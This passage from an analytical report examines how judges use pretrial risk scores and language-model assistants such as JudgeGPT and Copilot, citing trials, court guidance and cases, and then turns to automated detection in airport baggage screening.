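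All of these figures count a new arrest as a new crime, so the earlier objection that arrests depend on policing applies to testing a tool as well as to building one. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, its residents will have longer records and more new arrests, and the score will look accurate partly because the same patrols produced both. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the tool uses neither race nor geography, but a criminal record can still reflect both.

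Missed court dates are the better measure, but they are still a crude sign of danger or flight because a court may issue the same warrant for someone who fled the state as for someone who got the date wrong.

### What judges can see and what distracts them

A judge knows things that no one has entered into the software. APPR mentions the strength of the evidence, family ties, housing, mental health, arguments from both lawyers and information from victims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. This information is the main reason to expect a judge with a score to do better than the score alone.

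Judges also pick up what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. It can be hard to tell noise from useful information. A defendant who stares at the floor may be ashamed, frightened or indifferent, and the judge doesn't normally find out which.

Judges may also use less information than they think. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A 1975 study found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Some human decisions are therefore nearly as formulaic as the PSA, but nobody has written down or tested the formula.

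Researchers who compare judges with algorithms cannot simply assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. If two men both score 3 and the judge jails the one who threatened a witness in the corridor, the released man's good conduct is weak evidence of how the jailed man would have behaved. The makers of the PSA had a related problem. APPR's *Pretrial Readiness* explains that they collected 1.5 million cases but could analyse only about half, because in the others the person was detained or the data were incomplete.

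### The benchmark from 2018

Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this problem in a 2018 study of New York City bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Defendants whom only lenient judges released therefore showed what many of those jailed by strict judges would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

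Researchers trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed more defendants across the whole range of predicted risk, not just more of the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious.

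In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. Even a model that only imitated the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

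The study is still the usual benchmark for how much an algorithm might add, but it provides little evidence of what courts have gained from using one. Its model was more complex than the points tables that courts use, and no judge had to be persuaded to follow it. Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions with algorithmic ones where they made those mistakes gave better results, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

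### What happened when judges saw the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial. The judge saw the score in about half of these cases. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen it, so the score could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. The Utah trial had a similar design and covered 9,855 cases.

| Share of all cases | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
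|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge required no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 53% | 46% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5% | 6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Dane County made the recommended decision 70 per cent of the time, whether or not they saw the recommendation. An agreement rate alone therefore does not show whether recommendations influence judges' decisions.

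The judge also overrode the formula more often when it recommended cash bail, ordering a signature bond instead in 48 per cent of those cases. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge ordered cash bail in only 11 per cent.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the recommendation improved the judge's decisions. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have attended court and not been arrested even without it, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person went on to miss court or be arrested. Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change how often either mistake occurred. The result was similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. The judge also did not clearly become better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

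This null result is fairly precise, but it comes from about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method rather than the final analysis. A small benefit could still emerge. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Such opposite effects could partly cancel out in an average.

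Letting the formula decide would probably have made matters worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, particularly on non-white defendants. They got a similar result when they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to decide. Llama 3 is now old and received only those inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would decide with the whole case file.

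Whether the judge beats the formula depends partly on values here too. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if one unnecessary order of cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better.

In Utah, by contrast, judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended, and seeing the recommendation raised the share of people released without cash bail from 18 to 24 per cent. With this many cases, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Imai and colleagues find that the case for showing judges the recommendation grows stronger the more of a burden one considers cash bail itself to be. Someone who considers it a minor burden could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same data.

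The PSA calculated scores in the same way in both trials, but the local grids and the judges differed, so neither trial shows that the PSA is harsh or lenient in general. A county that wants to predict how the scores will affect its jail population has to compare the recommendations with its own judges' current decisions.

### Which overrides help

Judges elsewhere have also often departed from recommendations, and less formal evidence suggests that a new tool's effect can fade. Green and Chen describe a study of Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory for pretrial decisions in 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 per cent of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, then fell back towards its earlier level.

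Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac, as cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often overrode the score and that its influence declined over time. The defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with departures towards more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the score alone would explain, which suggests that some overrides reflected bias.

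Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the score. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is less secure than a trial result because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Judges may have known something about the people they imprisoned that made them a higher risk than others with the same score.

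Overrides can also improve on the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges, again using random assignment, and found that some outperformed the algorithm when they used their own discretion. The researchers then searched the case reports for facts the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

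The sample of judges is small, but the finding fits the distinction between useful information and noise. If a court's override records show that judges keep citing an out-of-state address as a reason for detention, the court can check how often such defendants miss court and tell the judges. Limiting the number of overrides instead would restrict the good judges as much as the poor ones.

### An experiment on combining a score with judgement

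Field studies rarely show how a score affects someone's thinking, so Green and Chen ran an online experiment with 554 members of the public. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released before trial. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as tools in real use. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again. A randomly chosen group also saw the tool's estimates, and everyone earned more money for more accurate answers.

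| | Without the score | With the score | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy reward (maximum 1) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False alarm rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score improved people's predictions by both measures. But as the paper's abstract emphasizes, people with the score still did worse than the score alone, so on average they would have done better by copying it.

Green and Chen measured how far seeing the score moved people's estimates towards it. For example, people without the score might put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, while people shown a score of 50 per cent put it at 42 per cent. The estimate has moved 12 of the 20 points towards the score, an influence of 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

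Participants responded to the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the tool gave a higher risk than participants had estimated unaided, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the tool's estimate 30 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 22 per cent of the time for white defendants.

Participants seem to have gone above the tool's score mainly because of facts such as past convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The tool had already counted many of these facts, so participants were counting them twice. A judge would make the same mistake if she saw a score of 5 and then raised it because of the long record that produced it, and training could warn her about this.

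More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. This weakens the common argument that judges will know when to ignore a score.

The experiment is weaker evidence about judges than about ordinary people. It also put human judgement at a disadvantage, because the profiles contained only the tool's five inputs plus race and gender, so participants had almost no extra information to help them improve on the tool. A judge in a live hearing has far more information, though the Utah judges decided from a file and so were closer to the participants' position.

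### How much to worry about automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, citing frequent overrides, modest trial effects and the tool's shrinking influence in Virginia. They think this should ease fears of automation bias, but note that research needs to follow judges for longer.

This is good evidence that judges don't simply sign whatever the formula recommends. It is weaker evidence that they are free of automation bias, because a judge can follow bad recommendations in some cases while overriding good ones in others. Suppose a judge rejects 30 of 100 recommendations, and 20 of the 70 she accepts are plainly wrong given what is in the case file. Her override rate looks healthy, but she has still missed 20 mistakes.

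Judges in these studies knew the tools as simple scores based on a few facts, and many had set bail for years without them. A tool that writes fluent reasons, or a court that gives its judges less time, could produce more deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which workload and thinking style affect how people respond to automated advice.

The override studies suggest that, with the scores courts use today, poor overrides are at least as large a problem as accepting scores uncritically. Training judges only to resist the scores could make the problem of poor overrides worse.

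### What *State v. Loomis* allows

The leading American decision on risk scores at sentencing addresses the danger that judges will simply obey the scores. The case began when Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation.

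Loomis argued that this violated due process. He said he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and that it took his gender into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also accepted that using gender made the predictions more accurate. Research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite gives this some support. It found that treating women like men can overstate women's risk.

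The court let judges consider a COMPAS score but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely serve the sentence in the community. A judge who considers it must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court also required any presentence report with COMPAS scores to carry five warnings:

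- The company's trade secrets prevent it from disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin's population.
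- The corrections department uses the tool for decisions such as treatment and supervision, and its developers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge a reason to be careful but no guidance on what to do differently. A judge who reads that a score may be too high for minority offenders still does not know whether it is too high for the man in front of her, or by how much. Local figures on error rates and on outcomes at each score would help her more than a general caution.

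The duty to give independent reasons has more force, because an appeal court can examine the reasons. But a judge who has seen a high score can usually find other facts in a long criminal record to support a severe sentence, and the score may have affected how serious those facts seemed to her. An appeal court could confirm that her other reasons were sufficient, but not that she would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

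## Using language models to prepare and draft rulings

A risk score gives a judge one number to weigh, but a large language model can supply the facts, the issues and the reasons for a ruling, so it can shape a decision well before it drafts one. The best evidence on how judges use such a tool comes from a large trial in Pakistan. Most of the judges' requests were for information or help with wording, but in nearly a fifth they handed over a substantial part of their own task.

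### A case passing through chambers

Judges in the UK's immigration tribunals may use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Training materials encourage them to generate case outlines, summaries of the evidence, timelines and lists of disputed issues, which can be used to fill in a decision template. The chatbot can then comment on whether the decision leaves anything out. Judges are not allowed to use it for analysis, and the courts service says the chatbot does not weigh evidence or arguments.

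Each step can still take something away from the judge's own thinking. The table adds legal research, which judges elsewhere also do with AI.

| Step | What the judge may no longer do | How an error might show |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology | Notice a gap, or two witnesses dating an event differently | A party compares the dates with the documents |
| Summary | Read a witness's own words, with their qualifications | A party complains that the ruling ignores evidence |
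| List of issues | Work out what the dispute turns on | A lawyer objects, or appeals on a point left undecided |
| Research | Come across the case that points the other way | An invented case fails a search; a missing one shows only if somebody knows it |
| Draft | Find out, by writing, that the reasons do not support the result | The reasons conflict with the evidence, though fluent prose can hide this |
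| Consistency check | Reread the ruling against the file | An omission that the ruling shares with the summary may never show |

Early errors are the most dangerous because later steps build on them. For example, an asylum appeal might have 600 pages of evidence. The appellant says police arrested her in March, but a police record dates the arrest to May. On page 412, a doctor explains that a head injury has damaged her memory for dates. The AI's chronology includes the conflicting dates but leaves out the doctor's letter because it describes no event in the story. The AI then summarises her account as inconsistent, lists her credibility as an issue, and drafts a finding that she is not credible.

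If the judge then asks the chatbot to compare her decision with the summary, it will find nothing missing. A comparison with all 600 pages might turn up the letter. The appellant's lawyer might also point it out if the judge sent both sides the chronology and the list of issues before the hearing and asked for corrections. That would take little effort, but it would help less when the appellant has no lawyer.

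AI can also add to what a judge considers. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes how US judge Allison Goddard uses it for timelines and transcript summaries. In technical cases, she also asks it which questions a judge should put to the parties. She says some of the suggestions are "junk", but a bad question only wastes a moment and doesn't carry the risk of a bad answer ending up in a ruling.

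### Marking the text or replacing it

How a tool presents its output affects whether it helps. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and asked them to find relevant text and judge the quality of the complaint. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw passages highlighted by the AI, some saw both, and some had no help.

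Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30 per cent with no loss on any measure of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students given both were faster than students with no help, but slower than those given only highlighting.

One likely reason is that a student who has to work with the complaint itself gains little from a one-sentence summary, while highlighting shows her where to look. A judge who must read the file is in a similar position. The experiment tested very short summaries on students, so it does not show that a good ten-page summary of a long file would be useless. Highlighting may also lead a reader to skim important passages that the tool left unmarked.

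Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their average time from 148 to 83 seconds, and the employees said it increased their trust in the summaries. The time saved could help a court, but a reviewer who trusts a summary more may also check it less carefully.

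### Deciding before or after the draft

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, mostly describes using AI after he has decided. In 2023 he became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. Legal Cheek quotes him saying that it did a task "which I knew the answer and could recognise an answer as being acceptable". Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he now uploads finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) gives another of his examples, in which a judge writes the judgment as normal and the AI then suggests edits to anonymise it.

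In each case the judge can compare the output with a view she already holds. Mistakes are still possible, such as a missed name that could identify a child, but they are unlikely to change who wins.

A draft ruling that reaches a judge before she has decided influences her more than a risk score does. It anchors her on a result and gives her reasons to accept it. Rejecting it also takes more work, because she has to write a different ruling, whereas rejecting a score only requires her to choose a different outcome. If approving the draft takes ten minutes and writing a new ruling takes three hours, a busy judge has a strong incentive to approve, even if she is naturally sceptical of machines.

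Some risk remains even when a judge decides a case before asking a model to draft the ruling, because writing the reasons also tests the decision. Judges sometimes change the result they had in mind when they find they cannot justify it. A judge who asks a model for reasons to dismiss an appeal will get them whether or not good ones exist. She could also ask for an equally strong draft allowing the appeal. If both read well, the quality of the prose is no evidence for either result, and she has to go back to the file.

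### How many judges use AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. About 62 per cent of the respondents used AI in their work at least occasionally, but relatively few used it daily or weekly. They used AI built into legal research services more often than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most had not been offered AI training by their court administration or did not know whether any was available.

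The random sample is a strength, but more than three quarters of the judges did not answer. About 69 of the 502 said they used AI. The true share in the sample would be 14 per cent if none of the judges who did not answer used AI, and 91 per cent if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI is used in federal chambers, but it is a weak guide to how many judges use it.

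Official purchases are another sign of adoption. Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a minister said that the Judicial Office in England and Wales bought 300 Copilot licences for senior "leadership judges" in July 2025. Researchers need the judges' actual requests to learn how they use the tool, because neither licences nor surveys show this.

### The trial of JudgeGPT

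Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build and test an assistant called JudgeGPT. The trial enrolled 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges.

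JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, a search engine picks the ten best-matching passages from 129,235 judgments and statutes and gives them to the model with the question. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages, which makes an invented citation easier to catch. But the search works by keywords, so it can miss a precedent that uses different words, and the judge will see no sign that anything is missing.

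The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. It covered research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and included repeated instructions to check the output against the sources. The general course covered law and technology but not how to use the tool.

| Group | Judges | Logins per judge by week 40 | Prompts per judge by week 40 |
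|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted course | 1,197 | Nearly 60 | More than 200 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | About 20 | Fewer than 50 |
| General course only | 182 | No access | No access |

Training clearly made judges use the tool more, but 60 logins in 40 weeks is only about three every two weeks. In the control group, 55 per cent of judges said afterwards that they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The share was about 13 percentage points higher among judges who took the targeted course. The trial therefore compares judges who had this particular tool with judges who often used other AI tools.

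### Whether the courts did better

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district in which a fifth of the judges had taken the targeted course resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's total. Judges did not report working longer hours. The increase is the trial's most striking result, but it is less certain than readers might expect from a randomised trial.

The official court records gave only district totals and stopped at the end of 2024, before the control group began its course in February 2025. The researchers therefore compared districts by the share of their judges in the first training group, which started in March 2024. That share depends partly on how many judges in a district volunteered, and a district with many keen volunteers may have been improving anyway. But the researchers found no significant differences between districts with higher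 and lower shares on the characteristics they measured before the trial, and only small differences in earlier trends.

The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. For a fifth of the judges to raise a district's output by 6.3 per cent, each would have to resolve almost a third more cases. That is a lot to expect from about five prompts a week, unless the course changed how judges worked in other ways or they passed its benefits on to colleagues. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake, but a court system should ask for an explanation before relying on the estimate that each dollar spent saves $38.50, which depends on the gain in output.

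Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals, to check whether the faster decisions were worse. Districts had about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and at typical exposure the rate fell by less than 1 per cent. This is decent evidence against a surge of obviously bad rulings, but it does not rule out errors that the losing party failed to notice, like the missing doctor's letter. These appeals also went to other judges in the same trial courts, and decisions by the higher courts will take years.

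They also used a language model to compare rulings that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later ruling higher in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges given JudgeGPT and the targeted course, against 42 per cent in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of 90 pairs. Their choices matched the model's 71 per cent of the time, about as often as they matched each other's.

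This suggests slightly better writing, but the evidence is weak because it covers only 259 judges, who had submitted the rulings through their courses, and the difference is only marginally significant. A language model may also favour prose that another language model has polished. The researchers found no increase in gender or religious bias in the wording of rulings, although neutrally worded rulings can still have biased outcomes.

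According to an appendix to the paper, access without targeted training may reduce the quality of rulings. In the main results, the estimated effect for the group given only access is positive, but too imprecise to show whether access improved or reduced quality.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The chat logs are the most useful part of the trial for finding out who is deciding. On average, more than half of a judge's requests were for information about law or procedure. In another 17 per cent, the judge had already made the decisions and wanted the AI to carry them out, for instance by simplifying a finished judgment for the parties.

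Mehmood and colleagues classed about 18 per cent as "substantive AI delegation", meaning that the judge asked the model to assess the right outcome, produce the reasoning or write the ruling, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Another described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

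Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, which is a fair description of most requests. But a judge who sent 200 prompts and delegated at the average rate would have done so about 36 times in 40 weeks, or nearly once a week. Those delegations matter to the people in the cases, even if the judge's other requests concerned grammar.

A judge can ask a language model how to rule and still make the decision independently. Judges also ask colleagues what they would do, and the judge in the smuggling case may have read the whole file and rejected the model's answer. To find out whether the model's answers are deciding cases, researchers would have to compare JudgeGPT's answers with the final rulings and check what else the judge had read.

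The targeted course shifted requests towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer. It also increased the share of tasks in which the judge had already decided. In their main text, the researchers report no fall in delegation itself, so a court that copies the course should not assume it will reduce delegation.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the productivity gains are probably a minimum, because newer models write better and make fewer mistakes than GPT-4. That may be right about speed, but better answers would also tempt judges to delegate more, and a judge who has seen fifty good drafts in a row will probably check the next one less carefully.

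### Invented material in two federal rulings

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that included quotations not found in the cases it cited. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in an order that named people who had no part in the lawsuit.

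The judges explained this in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. In Neals's chambers, an intern had violated the judge's policy by using ChatGPT for legal research. In Wingate's, a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both drafts reached the public record before the chambers had finished their usual review.

Several checks failed in turn. A ban on AI did not stop an intern from using it, and nobody looked up every quotation before the court published the ruling. A judge who read his order closely against the case file should have noticed that it named people unconnected to the case. The opposing lawyers, who had a strong interest in finding mistakes, did catch them, but only after the court had issued the rulings.

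Withdrawing a faulty order can also make it harder to examine. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, asked Wingate to explain the errors publicly and objected that he could not undo the ruling just by deleting it. She filed a copy of the original. A court that corrects an AI error should keep the faulty version on record so an appeal court and the parties can see what changed.

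Invented citations are among the easier AI errors to prevent. Someone who did not write the draft can look up every case, and Goddard's chambers also use AI to search for invented ones before an order goes out. In Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), the US judge Maritza Braswell worries that too much attention to these errors could distract from issues like bias and access to justice. It could also distract from omissions, because a ruling can cite only real cases, quote them correctly and still leave out the evidence that should have decided the appeal.

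### What courts' own rules require

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI but advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. It also warns that a party may hide instructions to the AI in a document as "white text", which a human reader does not see.

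Its most important requirement is that judges "must always read the underlying documents". This would have protected the asylum appellant, but it also limits how much time AI can save. A judge can use a summary to find the relevant pages among 600, but she still has to read them. Immigration judges have two weeks after a hearing to deliver a decision, and Eastern Eye puts the backlog at 104,400 asylum appeals. If the tribunals expect AI to reduce the backlog substantially, they need to explain which part of the work will take less time.

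In autumn 2026 the senior judiciary added a position statement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes the judiciary's approach as cautious but positive, with pilots ranging from summarising documents to transcription. Legal Cheek reports that the statement bars AI tools from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing the judge's reasoning and discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. A central steering group will oversee all development, pilots and use of AI tools, and judges can raise concerns with it.

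The statement gives the limit a firmer basis than the guidance did. The guidance discouraged using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots did not produce convincing reasoning, an objection that weakens as models improve. The statement's rule against letting AI determine outcomes applies however good the model is, but it is harder to enforce because a judge can sincerely believe she approved a draft on its merits when she would have decided differently without it.

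Courts also differ on whether judges should tell the parties that they used AI. Under the English guidance, judges generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The Washington Times (2025) reported in October that guidance for US federal courts recommends that judges consider disclosing their use of AI and be wary of delegating "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases.

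Under California's rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, any court that allows the use of generative AI must adopt a policy on it. The policy must require disclosure when a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, so one human edit could avoid the requirement. The rule covers judges only for tasks outside their role of deciding cases, so it does not require a judge to disclose that AI drafted her ruling.

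Lawyers know that law clerks exist and roughly what they do, but a litigant cannot guess whether software selected the evidence her judge read. This difference weakens the argument that judges need not disclose AI use because they do not announce which paragraphs a clerk drafted. A general notice that the court "may use AI" would not help the litigant much. A statement that AI had prepared the chronology would be more useful, particularly if it came with a copy of the chronology.

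Being open about AI use can also protect judges. In *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, a blog post for a security company, Zeller describes a published opinion from February 2026 in which an appeal judge questioned whether the trial judge had used AI improperly in an election case. Zeller argues that the article the appeal judge cited did not support the suggestion. A record of how the trial judge had used AI, if at all, could have settled the matter.

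### When a litigant suspects that AI decided

*Phillips v. Parlade*, which a federal court in Nevada decided in August 2026, shows how little a litigant can do with such a suspicion. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that T. Matthew Phillips had filed five motions in his divorce case. Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous because they lacked the heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES", which local rules required. Phillips said his motions contained the phrase, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that AI had read the motions and that the judge had not checked the result.

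If his account of the motions is correct, he found a real sign of careless review but only weak evidence that AI was used. A case-sensitive text search would make the same mistake, and a clerk in a hurry could too. A modern language model would probably recognise the heading in capitals or small letters.

Phillips sued Judge Parlade personally. Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from such claims for their judicial acts, even if they act wrongly or maliciously, but Phillips argued that a judge who leaves the whole decision to AI performs no judicial act. The court disagreed. Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that the court's test looks at the kind of act, including whether it is a normal judicial function and whether it concerns a case before the judge. Ruling on motions clearly qualifies, so the court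 dismissed the claim permanently without deciding whether Judge Parlade had used AI. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that she had.

Judicial immunity has limits. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes an appeal ruling that let a claim proceed against a judge over his treatment of a teenager who was in his courtroom for a vocational programme. He was plausibly not acting as a judge towards her. A judge who signs a ruling without reading it is still acting as a judge, so this limit would not apply.

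The decision means that a damages claim against the judge is the wrong way to object to a ruling delegated to AI, but it does not make such delegation lawful. A litigant can instead appeal, ask a higher court for a writ (an order to correct the lower court), ask the judge to reconsider, or complain to the body that disciplines judges. Vos's proposal that machines should decide only with the parties' consent would give the litigant a better argument, but it is not yet law.

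An appeal works best when the ruling contains a visible mistake. A litigant in Phillips's position could show the appeal court the heading in his motions and argue that the judge had misapplied the local rule, without having to prove anything about AI. An appeal court would probably uphold a legally sound ruling written by a machine, because it reviews the result and the reasons rather than how the judge arrived at them. The litigant could not tell from the ruling that no person had considered the case. A disciplinary body might be able to ask for the chat log and records of when the judge opened the documents, but only if the court had kept them.

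## Screening bags with automated detection

Unlike most court rulings, a bag check has a right answer, so psychologists can measure how well screeners and detectors work together. In their experiments, professional screeners found most of the bombs that a detector missed, but dismissed about half of another detector's correct alarms on explosives that were not yet part of a bomb. European certification has made alarm-only viewing possible, in which nobody looks at images that did not trigger an alarm.

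### From the scanner to the search table

Many X-ray machines show a bag from two directions about 90 degrees apart, while a computed tomography (CT) scanner produces a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. The colours in the image reflect density. According to *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, metal appears blue, organic material orange, objects of moderate density green and extremely dense ones black. Most objects appear partly transparent, so a laptop lying on a knife changes the knife's colour and makes its outline harder to see.

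Software analyses the scan and draws a red frame round anything suspicious. The screener then decides whether to let the bag through, and at many airports she has 15 seconds. If she rejects it, a colleague tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. Otherwise the passenger picks it up and leaves.

The frame can come from two kinds of software. According to CASRA, a Swiss research centre, explosives detection relies mainly on what an object is made of, while prohibited-item detection relies mainly on shape to find things like guns and knives. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which runs a common programme for testing security equipment, certifies the two functions separately and keeps a list for each (ECAC, 2026).

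Screeners can check an alarm about an object's shape more easily than one about its material. If the software frames a possible knife, the screener can turn the image and look for a blade. If it frames a block of explosive, she may see only an orange lump that could just as well be cheese. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes how screeners learn to recognise a complete bomb by its power source, trigger, detonator and wires. A bare explosive has none of these parts, but someone could add them after the checkpoint. Looking at the image for longer tells the screener little more about the lump, but a trace test can identify it.

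Some shape alarms are hard to judge too. Knives are smaller than guns and vary more, and screeners miss them more often.

### Three ways to divide the work

A screener can view every image without a detector, view every image with the detector's alarms marked, or view only the images with alarms. The example below compares the three using invented figures.

Suppose 100,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 10 of them contain weapons. A detector with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent flags 9 of those 10 bags and 9,999 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 1,112 is for a weapon.

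Under alarm-only viewing, screeners look only at the 10,008 flagged images. If they wrongly clear 20 per cent of the true alarms, they catch 7.2 of the 10 weapons on average, or 72 per cent. If they also view the unflagged bags and find 60 per cent of the weapons there, they catch another 0.6, for a total of 78 per cent.

| Arrangement | Images a person views | Weapons caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every image, no detector | 100,000 | 60% |
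| Every image, alarms marked | 100,000 | 78% |
| Only images with alarms | 10,008 | 72% |
| Staff search every flagged bag; screeners view the rest | 89,992 | 96% |

The first row assumes that screeners working without a detector also find 60 per cent of weapons. If they found more than 72 per cent, they would do better alone than under alarm-only viewing.

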